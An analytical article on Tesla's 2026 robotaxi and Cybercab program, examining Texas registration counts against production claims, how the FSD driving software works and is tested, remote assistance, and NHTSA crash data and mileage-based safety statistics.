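The best public count comes from Texas, where new state rules that took effect on May 28 require companies to register the vehicles they operate without a driver. Tesla's first list had 42 vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Cybercabs were added only at the end of August. Alvarez and Juurikas (2026), in *Tesla adds 45 Cybercabs to its Texas robotaxi fleet*, found 45 of them and 269 Model Ys on the list on August 31. When paid rides began on September 3, the list still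 had 45 Cybercabs but had grown to 420 vehicles in total, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

| Date in 2026 | Cybercabs registered in Texas | Added since the previous date | Average added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3 | 45 | – | – |
| October 10 | 319 | 274 | 7 |
| October 21 | 449 | 130 | 12 |
| November 17 | 773 | 324 | 12 |
| November 26 | 1,107 | 334 | 37 |
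| December 4 | 1,224 | 117 | 15 |

The daily averages fluctuate because Tesla registers cars in batches. The count stood at 573 from late October until the afternoon of November 17, when Tesla added 200 Cybercabs at once, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). On November 26, Thanksgiving Day, Tesla added another 285, which it certainly didn't build in one day. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, notes that the state lets Tesla maintain its own list, so the dates show when Tesla made the entries.

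A longer period smooths out some of this. Between October 21 and December 4, Tesla registered 775 Cybercabs in 44 days, or about 18 a day. At that rate it would register about 6,400 a year, roughly 5% of the Texas line's stated capacity.

The estimated production rate depends on the start date. Counting from just after the November 17 batch gives about 27 a day, or 9,700 a year, while counting from just after the Thanksgiving batch gives about 15 a day, or 5,300 a year. Both annual figures are far below 125,000.

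### Why registrations are not production

A Texas registration allows Tesla to operate the car there without a driver. The car may have left the factory the week it was registered or months earlier. Tesla had at least 200 Cybercabs at the plant in July but none on the list until late August, so some of the cars it registered in the fall had probably been waiting since the summer. IT之家 also describes a video from the weekend before the November 17 batch of more than 50 Cybercabs in a Dallas parking lot, with more on a transporter nearby. Paid Cybercab rides in Dallas began on November 19.

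Registrations can rise faster than production when a company works through a stock of finished cars, and they can also rise more slowly. The Texas list omits cars that Tesla has built but not yet registered, uses only for testing or display, or has sent to other states. But the list is a better guide to production than it would be for an ordinary car, because Tesla had sold no Cybercabs to the public by the October call and ran nearly all of its Cybercab service in Texas through early December.

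If Tesla had built all 1,224 registered cars after it announced the start of production on April 22, it would have averaged between five and six a day. The true average is probably higher, because some cars aren't on the list. Tesla reported building 464,391 vehicles in the third quarter, all but 7,004 of them Model 3s and Model Ys. The remainder includes the Cybertruck and presumably the Cybercab. Even if all of them had been Cybercabs, the annual rate would have been about 28,000, less than a quarter of the stated capacity.

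A car can be registered before it starts carrying passengers. Hale reported that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs on the list in late November. Riders can log only the cars they come across, so more were probably in service, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many had not yet started carrying passengers.

Musk told investors on October 21 that the Austin Cybercab fleet had grown tenfold since its launch. The number of Cybercabs registered in Texas had risen from 45 to 449, almost exactly tenfold, so he may well have been counting registered cars. If so, the tenfold figure doesn't show how many were giving rides.

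### Two million a year

In October 2024, Musk forecast volume production for 2026 and gave a target of at least 2 million Cybercabs a year, built in more than one factory. That is more than 300 times the recent pace of registrations in Texas, and more than Tesla's output of all models in the year to September 2026.

Tesla intends to end Cybertruck production in Texas by late summer 2027 to make room for the Cybercab, and in November it announced a €3 billion expansion in Berlin with a new plant that could build up to 1 million Cybercabs a year, IT之家 reported. The Berlin plant would not start production until 2029.

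Those plans don't add up to 2 million yet. The Cybertruck line has the same stated capacity as the Cybercab line, more than 125,000 a year. If Tesla converted the Cybertruck line to make Cybercabs at the same rate, Texas could make about 250,000 a year. With Berlin at full capacity, the total would be 1.25 million. To make the remaining 750,000, Tesla would have to build more factories or make the Texas line run several times faster, as Musk says the unboxed process will allow.

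### Has the steep rise come?

Tesla registered about 7 Cybercabs a day between September 3 and October 10 and about 18 a day between October 21 and December 4, increasing the number of cars available for the robotaxi service. This is the strongest evidence for the steep rise that Musk predicted in April.

The increase in registrations is much weaker evidence of a steep rise in production. Tesla had little reason to register Cybercabs before paid rides began, and by then it had a stock of finished cars. Without knowing the size of that stock, nobody outside Tesla can tell how much of the increase came from new production. As of December 4, production had most likely picked up from a very low level but had not yet begun to rise steeply.

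If the pace of registrations kept doubling about every six weeks, as it did this fall, it would match the Texas line's stated capacity around May 2027. Tesla would then be registering more than 340 Cybercabs a day, a rate it could not sustain for long by drawing on cars already parked outside the factory.

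## How the driving software works and what must be tested before the human leaves the car

Tesla's driving software runs on a computer inside the car and turns camera images into commands for the steering, accelerator and brakes.

### From camera images to steering

A current Model Y has eight cameras that together cover every side of the car. Many times a second, the car's computer feeds their latest images into a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, another program adjusts these values little by little until the network's output is close to what Tesla wants.

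The first part of the network, the vision encoder, turns the images into a numerical description of the scene, including where the road goes and how far away other vehicles are. Later parts use that description and the route to compute a path for the next few seconds. The car steers and brakes to follow that path until new images arrive a moment later and the network computes a new one.

Tesla calls this design "end-to-end" because one trained system covers everything from pixels to controls. In the older approach, engineers write separate programs to find objects, predict their movements and apply driving rules. Rules are easier to inspect than a trained system, but nobody can write one for every situation.

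Tesla trains the network partly on recordings from its customers' cars. In the simplest method, the network learns to copy what a human driver did in the same situation. This works less well for rare dangers because few recordings show them. Tesla therefore also uses reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. To improve how the cars handle small animals, for example, Tesla trained version 14.3 on harder cases and rewarded it for taking safe action earlier, according to the release notes in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026).

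The drawback is that engineers can't read the parameters to find out what the car will do at a flooded underpass, so they have to test it. An update that improves driving in most places can make it worse at an intersection that the previous version handled well, so Tesla has to repeat much of the testing for each major version.

### Versions 14.3 and 15

Tesla released version 14.3 to a first group of owners in early April 2026. It had rewritten the compiler, which translates the network into instructions for the car's chip, and said this made reactions 20% faster. Tesla didn't give the earlier reaction time, but if it was a quarter of a second, the new one would be a fifth of a second, and a car going 55 miles an hour would travel about four feet less before reacting.

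Tesla also said that the software in 14.3 could now keep control through some temporary faults and recover without the driver's help. This change matters more for a robotaxi because the Cybercab has no steering wheel, so a passenger can't take over during a fault as an owner could in a car that has one.

Version 15 is a bigger change. On April 9, Musk wrote on X that it would be "the large model", which Teslarati described as having ten times as many parameters. By July, the driverless Model Ys were running an early version. Elluswamy said Tesla had planned seven major improvements and had put about 40% of that work into the robotaxis, according to Sina Finance's *Full text* (2026), a translated transcript of the July call.

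Car owners had to wait until November 21, when Tesla began sending version 15 to a first group. It planned a wider release for December. *Tesla FSD v15 startet* (Schock, 2026) reports that the first build apparently went only to recent Model Ys in the United States and Canada. The build has a new vision encoder, trained on millions of internet videos, which Tesla also uses in its robotaxis and its Optimus robot. Tesla says the car is better at spotting debris and small animals, avoids deep standing water and chooses more suitable speeds in bad weather.

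The Cybercab also runs version 15. In October, Elluswamy said version 15 would bring customers the software used in the Cybercab and the Model Y robotaxis (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). But the Cybercab is lighter than a Model Y and has front-wheel drive, so it can respond differently to the same command. Tesla collected driving data specific to the new chassis using the Cybercabs it had fitted with steering wheels and pedals (Dolphin Research, 2026, *TSLA (2Q26 Trans)*).

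Tesla claims that version 15's new encoder improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. A critical intervention is when a human takes over from the software to prevent danger. But Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla didn't say how far the previous version drove between such interventions, or under what conditions.

*Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) cites Electrek's estimate that version 15 would go about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which implies about 2,000 miles for the previous version. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported figures of 724 highway miles for version 13.2 and 85 for version 12.5. These numbers suggest rapid improvement, but they don't form a reliable series because volunteers supplied the older ones and highways are easier than city streets.

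Software that rarely alarms an individual owner could still cause frequent trouble in a large taxi fleet. At one critical intervention every 50,000 miles, a fleet of 1,000 taxis each driving 200 miles a day would run into about four situations a day in which a human driver would have intervened, with no driver there to do so. Many of those situations might still end harmlessly, and robotaxis may do better than owners' cars because they stay in areas that Tesla has tested.

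### Why Hardware 3 cannot drive unsupervised

Hardware 3 and AI4 are two generations of Tesla's in-car computer. The robotaxi Model Ys use the standard AI4 computer. They differ from customers' cars in little more than an extra communications module and a rear-camera washer, according to IT之家's *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载* (2026).

Musk told investors in April that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve Unsupervised FSD", according to Alvarez. Musk said Tesla had once thought it would be capable of this. But he said it has only one eighth of the memory bandwidth of AI4, meaning the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second.

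The network's parameters are stored in that memory, and the chip has to fetch them whenever the network runs. Musk was talking about autoregressive transformers, which produce their output piece by piece, each piece depending on the earlier ones. The chip may therefore have to fetch the same parameters many times for a single decision. A faster processor doesn't help if it spends most of its time waiting for data.

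If fetching the parameters took AI4 25 milliseconds, for example, it would take Hardware 3 200 milliseconds. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels a little over two feet in 25 milliseconds and 19 feet in 200. Tesla can shrink the network to make it faster, but a smaller network usually drives worse.

Tesla made V14 Lite for Hardware 3 by distilling the software, which means training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. Elluswamy had promised it for the end of June, and it began reaching cars in late July. IT之家 expected it to be the last major version for these cars unless Tesla upgrades their computers.

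Some owners of these cars had already paid for unsupervised driving. In April, Musk offered them a discounted trade-in for a car with AI4. He also said Tesla would offer to replace the computer and cameras, and would need small factories in major cities to do the work because service centers would be too slow. He gave no price or starting date. In July, he said he would rather install a newer board, probably the improved AI4 that he expected to enter production around mid-2027.

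In October, shareholders asked when these owners would learn whether the upgrade would be free. The question ranked fifth by the number of shares its supporters held, but Lambert reported that Tesla skipped it and answered lower-ranked questions.

Tesla was wrong about Hardware 3, so owners have reason to doubt its assurances about AI4. The evidence for AI4 is much better, though, because cars with it already carry passengers with nobody in the front seats. Those cars operate only in limited areas, and Tesla has yet to show that AI4 is enough everywhere its customers drive.

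### Cameras alone, or with lidar and radar

Tesla's reliance on cameras alone is unusual. Most robotaxi developers also use lidar and radar.

Camera images show signs and the color of traffic lights, but the software has to work out distances from them. Low sun can wash out part of an image, and cameras receive less light in the dark. Lidar measures distance directly by timing the return of laser pulses. It works as well at night as by day, but fog and heavy rain scatter the pulses. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog much more easily, and it can measure how fast an object is approaching. Its images are coarser, though, and don't show the writing on signs.

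The main argument for combining cameras with radar is that they tend to fail in different conditions. If cameras miss one obstacle in 10,000 and radar misses one in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will miss only one in 10 million. Adding more cameras helps much less, because the same fog affects all of them.

However, real sensor failures aren't fully independent. Heavy rain weakens cameras and lidar at the same time. If radar detects an obstacle where the cameras show an empty road, the software also has to decide which sensor to rely on. If it always brakes in such cases, the car will stop for things that aren't there.

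Elluswamy argued in July that Tesla had disproved experts who said safe driving required lidar, radar and high-definition maps, which are detailed surveys of every street. His evidence was that the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities without a major accident. That shows a car can carry passengers with cameras alone. But 380,000 miles is about what 30 average American drivers cover in a year, which is too little to show that cameras alone are as safe as cameras with lidar. All of those miles were in Texas and Florida, where it rarely snows.

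Cost is a weaker argument against extra sensors in a taxi than in a private car, because a taxi spreads their price over many more miles. But Tesla puts its driving hardware in every car it sells, and many of its customers don't pay for FSD. Adding lidar would also make Tesla's existing recordings less useful, because they contain no lidar data for a new network to learn from. Tesla therefore has a strong business reason to stay with cameras, whether or not they are the safest choice.

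Tesla isn't alone in this. By May 2026, the Chinese carmaker Xpeng had begun mass-producing a robotaxi that also relies on vision.

Sun glare is a known weak point. On the April call, Wells Fargo analyst Colin Langan asked about Musk's earlier claim that "direct photon counting", a way of using the camera's raw signal, had solved it. NHTSA had written that it was still waiting to hear when Tesla had introduced the fix. Moravy replied that Tesla had changed its cameras some months earlier and that the agency was asking about older vehicles. Elluswamy added that recent software won't let FSD run if residue or something else blocks a camera's view.

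That rule is sensible for an owner, who can drive the car home. A driverless car that loses its view in traffic still has to get out of the way using only its remaining cameras. The washer on the robotaxis' rear camera helps with dirt but not with low sun or fog.

Some states are considering rules about which sensors a driverless car must have. In July, a Tesla executive called New Jersey's approach disappointing and said regulators should set safety goals and let companies decide how to meet them. That position is reasonable if a company can prove it meets the goals. Because accidents are rare, proving this takes far more miles than Tesla had driven at the time, so a state that wants protection sooner has some reason to require a second kind of sensor.

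### How Tesla decides that a city is ready

On the April call, Langan asked which measurements gave Tesla the confidence to expand. Elluswamy said the company runs a test fleet across the United States with employees on board. When an employee intervenes, Tesla reconstructs the situation, both in practice and in a simulator that uses neural networks, to find out what the car would have done alone. It uses these results to decide whether to expand. Elluswamy said Tesla also tracks miles per intervention, per accident and per fatality, but he didn't give the figures or say what level a city must reach.

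Tesla needs the simulation because interventions are a poor measure of danger. A careful employee may brake when the car was about to brake anyway, and if Tesla counted every such case as a crash, it would never remove the human.

But the result depends heavily on the simulator's accuracy. Suppose test cars drive a million miles and employees intervene 1,000 times. If the simulator predicts that 990 of those cases would have ended harmlessly and 10 in a collision, Tesla would expect one collision every 100,000 miles. If the simulator is wrong about 10 of the 990, the true rate is twice as high. The simulator also has to predict how other people would have reacted, which is hardest in the unusual situations that matter most. And if Tesla trained it on the same recordings as the driving software, both could make the same mistakes.

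Tesla also uses data from customers, who had driven close to 10 billion miles with FSD by April. That is enough to reveal very rare events, but the customers were supervising the software, so Tesla still has to estimate what would have happened without their supervision.

The final decision to remove the human depends partly on location. Musk said a city may have a complex intersection, bad road markings or difficult weather, and that Tesla would release unsupervised driving to customers gradually as it confirmed each area was safe. In July, Elluswamy said new cities took relatively little work and that Tesla expected eventually to open whole states at once. Both can be true if the software handles most streets without local preparation, but a statewide launch would include many intersections that Tesla's employees have never tested.

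Tesla has published more about its tests of FSD (Supervised) in Europe. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, the company ran over 230,000 tests, each involving a feature such as a crosswalk or roundabout, on fixed routes in six cities. It reported no safety-critical events and an overall pass rate above 99%.

Handling 99% of situations correctly is good for a supervised car but would be far too low a rate for a driverless fleet. Musk calls the remaining work the "march of nines", meaning the climb from 99% to 99.9% and beyond. The table assumes that each taxi meets 500 such situations a day.

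| Situations handled correctly | Failures per taxi | Failures in a fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 a day | 5,000 a day |
| 99.9% | 1 every 2 days | 500 a day |
| 99.99% | 1 every 20 days | 50 a day |
| 99.999% | 1 every 200 days | 5 a day |
| 99.99999% | 1 every 55 years | 1 every 20 days |

Most of these failures would be minor, such as stopping in slightly the wrong place. Musk named a target on the July call, but Sina Finance reports it as 99.999% and Dolphin Research as 99.99999%. He doesn't say what he is counting in either account. One failure per 100,000 trips would be far better than one per 100,000 intersections, since a single trip can include dozens of intersections.

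### Stuck cars and remote help

Musk said in April that the biggest limit on wider deployment was cars that freeze, block turn lanes or keep circling a closed road. If Tesla makes the software less cautious, cars will get stuck less often at railroad tracks, but they may also cross when they shouldn't. Better perception helps with both problems, because a car that can tell an empty track from a dangerous one doesn't need to be so cautious.

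Circling is a different kind of fault because each decision may be reasonable. The route calls for a turn, and the car correctly avoids driving into a construction site. To stop circling, the software has to keep track of the streets it has already tried and choose another way. Version 15's navigation learns from routes that other Teslas took, which could help, but so far it does this only near the start and end of a trip.

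A supervising owner can end most of these problems in seconds by pressing the accelerator or taking the next street. These interventions aren't critical, because nobody was in danger, so Tesla's 25-fold claim doesn't cover the problem that Musk called the biggest.

Nedelea describes a small example from a roughly 25-minute drive by Sawyer Merritt, who posts videos about Tesla. Merritt found version 15 more cautious around pedestrians than version 14. When he tapped a different parking space on the screen from the one the software had picked, nothing happened, so he had to take over, select the space and turn FSD back on, which a Cybercab passenger couldn't have done.

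In a robotaxi, help has to come from Tesla's remote staff, who could free a stuck car in two ways. With remote assistance, an employee looks at the camera images and gives the car an instruction, such as a new route, but the car still drives itself. With remote driving, the employee controls the steering and brakes, so a delayed or broken connection can be dangerous.

Musk says Tesla's cars can drive safely without a connection, which suggests they don't depend on remote driving in normal service. They do need a connection when something goes wrong. In July, he said robotaxis must not get stranded where there is no cellular coverage, and gave this as a reason for putting Starlink in the Cybercab. He didn't say whether staff can steer a stuck car, how often they step in or how many cars each employee looks after. The last two affect cost as well as safety. If every taxi needed ten minutes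 of help a day, a fleet of 1,000 would need about 167 hours of staff time a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts with no breaks.

### Waiting for a safer version

Musk argued that deploying at large scale makes no sense while Tesla knows of major software improvements that would make the cars safer. But Tesla will probably always know of some. A version 16 will presumably follow version 15, and Musk has already announced better computers. In August, Electrek complained that Tesla was calling version 15 a "step-change", just as it had versions 13 and 14.

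The argument also conflicts with Musk's claim, on the same call, that version 14 was already significantly safer than a human driver. If that is true, waiting allows crashes that the software would have prevented. Suppose human drivers crash once every 500,000 miles and the current software once every million. If passengers drive themselves for 100 million miles while Tesla waits, they have 200 crashes. If robotaxis carry them instead and 40% of the taxis' miles are empty, the taxis drive 167 million miles and have 167 crashes. Deploying now would prevent 33 crashes, and Tesla could still install the safer version in every car when it is ready.

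On these assumptions, a robotaxi has to be about 1.7 times as safe per mile as a human driver to break even on safety, largely because of the miles it drives empty.

Tesla has better reasons to wait. It may not be sure that the current version is safer, since its estimate depends on simulations and on miles that humans supervised. Dolphin Research's summary of the July call includes the concern that an early accident could lead to tighter rules and delay the service for years. Also, if a new version is a month away, testing the old one in ten more cities and then starting again may be wasteful. That last reason gets weaker the further away the new version is, and in April, version 15 was at least seven months from its first customers.

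Musk's argument could allow deployment if Tesla set a standard in advance. For example, Tesla could decide to expand once it was confident that the current version would stay below set limits on the collisions it causes per million miles and the share of trips on which it blocks traffic. It could then deploy that version without waiting for a better one, and update the cars later. The march of nines could become such a standard if Tesla specified what it was counting and how many nines it needed.

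By July, Tesla was using an early version of the unfinished version 15 in cars with no one in the front seats. It opened its robotaxi service in three Florida cities that month.

Version 15 has reached its first customers, but they still have to supervise it, and Tesla doesn't expect to change that until about the second quarter of 2027. Since Tesla says customers' cars will use the same software as its robotaxis, the remaining delay seems to have more to do with testing and permission than with waiting for a new version. If Tesla still requires supervision in mid-2027 because it expects version 16 to be safer, the same reason could justify waiting after any version.

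## What the crash and mileage data show about safety

On the April 22 call, Musk said Tesla's driverless expansion had injured nobody, and Elluswamy said the company had had "zero incidents". Two months earlier, Tesla had already told NHTSA about 14 robotaxi crashes, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Elluswamy's statement can be true only if he excluded every car with a safety monitor.

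Transcripts of Musk's opening remarks differ. In Alvarez's version, he wants to avoid "a single accident or injury" and says Tesla has not had one. Equibles's transcript and MarketBeat's summary have "a single accidental injury" instead. The phrases sound almost identical, but Musk was denying that there had been any accidents only if he said the first. He probably said "accidental injury", because later in the call he claimed no injuries "and certainly no fatalities" but made no claim about accidents.

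Elluswamy made a broader claim. When an investor asked about safety "given the recent NHTSA incident filings", he replied that zero incidents was "what the NHTSA filing also shows". Tesla eventually reported 17 crashes from July 2025 through March 2026, all in Austin and all with a monitor aboard. Two caused minor injuries. Tesla reported no crash of a driverless car until May. Elluswamy was right about the driverless cars, which had been running in small numbers since January, but wrong about the robotaxi service as a whole. He didn't say which he meant, so an investor could easily have concluded that Tesla had no crashes on file.

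### What Tesla has to report

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) noted in a 2026 comment to NHTSA that the agency's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, is the only national rule that makes companies report crashes of cars with driving automation. It applies if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. According to NHTSA, the company must then report any crash that kills someone, sends someone to the hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow or causes certain property damage.

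NHTSA's amended crash-reporting rules took effect on June 16, 2025, six days before Robotaxi opened. Companies no longer have to report a crash if another vehicle hit their driverless car and caused less than $1,000 of damage and nothing more serious, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. They must still report minor damage if their own car hit something, which is probably why Tesla's filings include scraped curbs. Waymo's older reports include some minor collisions that Tesla has never had to disclose, so the two companies' totals aren't directly comparable.

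The data collected under the order also doesn't include a crash rate. When NHTSA first published the data in 2022, it warned that the counts were not adjusted for fleet size or miles driven, because manufacturers had that information but did not report it.

### What Tesla withheld until May 2026

Each report includes a written account of the crash. For most of a year, Tesla marked every account as confidential business information, so the public could see only basic fields such as the car's speed and what it hit. No other operator of automated cars did this, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Tesla argued that competitors could use the accounts to judge its progress and that publishing them would harm it financially.

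In May 2026, Tesla refiled all 17 crash reports with the accounts included, and the accounts made Tesla look better. In one crash, a pedicab had clipped the mirror of a Tesla waiting at a red light. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* had stated in January that the robotaxi hit a cyclist, which was a natural reading of the report's basic fields.

Alvarez (2026), in *FULL CONTEXT*, sorts the 17 crashes by cause. In eight, another road user hit the Tesla, which was standing still in six of them. In two, a remote employee was driving. In the other seven, the car hit something while the software was in control. One of those involved a dog that ran into the road and then ran off, and another followed a puncture. In the remaining five, the software drove into a stationary object: a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a wooden pole, a curb and a parked tow truck.

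These were minor scrapes, and the average speed across all 17 crashes was 5.9 miles an hour. But the collisions with chains are a little worrying. A Tesla in Austin hit a chain while turning into a parking lot in September 2025, and eight months later a driverless Tesla in Dallas did the same at another lot.

### One crash every 55,000 miles

Electrek's January article also contained the most widely repeated estimate of Tesla's crash rate. It divided about 500,000 miles, read from a chart in Tesla's results, by the nine crashes reported through November 2025, which gave one crash every 55,000 miles. American drivers average one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or one crash every 200,000 miles if estimated unreported crashes are included. Tesla's cars therefore appeared to crash nine times as often as human drivers by the first measure and nearly four times as often by the second.

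Fortune (2026) reached almost the same rate in February, with 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's own figure for human drivers, one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and put the robotaxis at about four times the human rate.

The mileage in both estimates is uncertain. Fortune's figure for the fleet's paid miles by November was 700,000, while Electrek's was 500,000. Paid miles also exclude driving between rides, although at least nine of the 17 crashes happened with no passenger in the car. If the cars drove 40% of their miles empty, 800,000 paid miles would correspond to about 1.33 million total miles, and the 14 crashes would average about one every 95,000 miles.

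The two sets of figures also cover different kinds of crash, since few people call the police about something as minor as a scraped curb. Judging by Tesla's accounts, perhaps five of its crashes through January were serious enough that they might have appeared in police statistics if a human had been driving: one with a fence, two with SUVs, one with a car going the wrong way in a parking lot and one with a city bus.

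| Crashes counted | Miles driven | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 9 crashes (Electrek) | 500,000 | 55,000 |
| Tesla, 14 crashes (Fortune) | 800,000 | 57,000 |
| Tesla, the same 14, with empty miles added | 1.33 million | 95,000 |
| Tesla, perhaps 5 likely to reach the police, with empty miles added | 1.33 million | 267,000 |
| US drivers, including unreported crashes | – | 200,000 |
| US drivers, police-reported crashes only | – | 500,000 |

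In the comparison most favorable to Tesla, its robotaxis had one crash per 267,000 miles and human drivers had one per 500,000, which makes the robotaxi rate nearly twice the human rate. With only five robotaxi crashes, the difference could be bad luck. If the robotaxis were exactly as safe as human drivers, they would still have five or more such crashes in 1.33 million miles about one time in eight.

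The human average includes crashes that another driver caused, so removing such crashes only from Tesla's total would be unfair.

The comparison with the national average makes Tesla look worse than it should, because that average includes highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than the city streets where Tesla's taxis mainly drove. The monitors had the opposite effect, since their job was to prevent crashes. The early record therefore can't establish how safe the software was by itself, and it doesn't support Musk's claim that version 14 was already safer than a human driver.

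### How far the driverless cars have driven

Counting only crashes of driverless cars removes the effect of safety monitors, but calculating a crash rate then requires a mileage figure that also excludes monitored rides. Tesla's robotaxis had covered 2.4 million paid miles by July 2026, while the unsupervised total Elluswamy cited that month was a little over 380,000.

Published totals for the fall range from about 2 million to more than 3.3 million unsupervised miles, mostly because they were measured on different dates. Tesla's third-quarter results, as 苏 reported, put the total at nearly 3.2 million kilometers (just under 2 million miles) through September 30. The 3.3 million figure dates from around the October 21 earnings call. Tesla said the mileage was growing by a double-digit percentage each week, and a questioner on the call put the growth at about 15%. At that rate, the cars would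 have driven another 1.1 million miles in those three weeks, bringing the total to about 3.1 million.

On December 3, Tesla claimed over 10 million miles. To reach that total from 3.3 million, the fleet would have had to average about 156,000 miles a day. That is possible for a fleet growing so quickly, but Tesla may also have counted differently, since it described these miles only as autonomous.

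### Crashes with no monitor in the car

Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 24 crashes of driverless Teslas in NHTSA's data from May through September in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. Over nearly 2 million miles, that is one crash every 83,000 miles, compared with an estimated one every 200,000 for human drivers, including unreported crashes. Tesla's count includes incidents that few people would call a crash, such as driving over a pothole, so the true gap is probably smaller.

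The available figures suggest that robotaxi crashes have been rising more slowly than miles, contrary to what the newsletter Motorhead argues. By Motorhead's own count, there were three crashes a month from May through July, nine in August and six in September, so the total tripled from six in the second quarter to 18 in the third. 苏 reported that cumulative driverless mileage had grown eightfold since the previous quarter, which implies about 250,000 miles by the end of June and 1.75 million more over the summer. On those figures, the cars went from one crash every 42,000 miles to one every 97,000.

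The improvement could also be luck. If the crash rate had stayed the same, there would have been about a 7% chance that six or more of the 24 crashes fell in the first eighth of the miles.

One of the September crashes ended the injury-free record Musk had described in April. It was probably the Dallas crash listed in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. A Model Y with two riders drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 miles an hour, and one rider later said they had sought medical care. The federal data classifies this as a minor injury "with hospitalization", which sounds more serious than the incident described.

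The Cybercab's own record is still very short. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes reported by mid-November. Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and the other four involved test cars with steering wheels and human drivers in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah. One Cybercab crossed a sidewalk and drove off the curb at 3 miles an hour, while a crash in Florida happened at 53 miles an hour.

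Accounts of the injuries differ. Loynds writes that a 5-mile-an-hour crash in Austin caused a minor injury that involved a hospital. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report on the same eight crashes, says that both reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver and that none of the driverless cars was going faster than about 5 miles an hour. If Webtekno is right, the Cybercab had not yet injured anyone in driverless service.

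### Crashes by remote drivers

Crash reports show that Tesla's remote staff steer stuck cars, though Musk hasn't said whether they can. In May 2026, a driverless Model Y stopped on a dead-end street in Houston. A remote employee trying to get it out drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles an hour, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In two earlier crashes with monitors aboard, one remote driver went up a curb and hit a metal fence, and another hit a construction barricade.

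By September, Motorhead had found five such crashes, three of them in driverless cars. In at least four, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the employee took over. Tesla reported the driving system as engaged in all five, although a human was steering. The rule covering the 30 seconds around a crash may explain why, but anyone who counts only the basic fields will blame the software for some human mistakes.

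Electrek noted that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, and Loynds repeated the point. Takeovers that went well would not appear in crash reports. Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff take over, so the five crashes could be a tiny or a large share of all takeovers.

Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had never used remote driving on the road. Its staff send suggestions that the car can reject. Waymo has a tool for moving a stuck car forward at 2 miles an hour with the steering fixed, but said it had used this only in training. Motorhead looked at more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and found no crash during remote driving.

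### How many miles it takes to show that few people die

A few million miles are enough to roughly estimate the rate of minor crashes. With 24 crashes in 2 million miles, the true rate is probably between one every 56,000 miles and one every 130,000. The injury rate is much less certain. With one injury in the same distance, it could be anywhere from one every 360,000 miles to one every 79 million.

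Deaths are rarer still. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travel. Suppose a fleet has a constant death rate of r per mile and each death is independent of the others. The chance that it drives N miles without one is then

$$P(\text{no deaths}) = e^{-rN}$$

Statisticians usually rule out a rate if it would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when rN is about 3, because e⁻³ is roughly 0.05. So after N miles without a death, the highest plausible rate is about 3/N.

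A fleet is shown to be at least as safe as the human average if 3/N is no higher than 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. N must therefore be at least 250 million miles (3 divided by 0.000000012). The table applies the formula to Tesla's driverless mileage, assuming no deaths.

| Date in 2026 | Driverless miles | Highest plausible death rate per 100 million miles | Compared with human average |
|---|---|---|---|
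| July 22 | 380,000 | 789 | 658 times |
| September 30 | 2 million | 150 | 125 times |
| October 21 | 3.3 million | 91 | 76 times |
| December 3 | 10 million | 30 | 25 times |
| – | 250 million | 1.2 | Equal |

The table shows that a fleet 25 times as deadly as human drivers could, with a little luck, still have driven 10 million miles without killing anyone. It doesn't suggest that Tesla's cars are that deadly. Average human drivers have about an 89% chance of covering that distance without a death. Musk's remark in April that there had been no fatalities was therefore almost no evidence either way.

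At 156,000 miles a day, the fleet would need more than four years to go from 10 million miles to 250 million, though a larger fleet could do it much faster. A single death before then, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles.

The calculation also assumes that the cars and roads stay the same, which they won't. Tesla changed from software version 14 to version 15 and began adding a different car in September. The old miles overstate the risk if the new software is better, and understate it if Tesla moves onto faster roads.

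### How Waymo measures safety

Because deaths are so rare, Waymo's researchers focus on more common outcomes that are still serious. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, looking at airbag deployments, injuries and serious injuries. It found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians.

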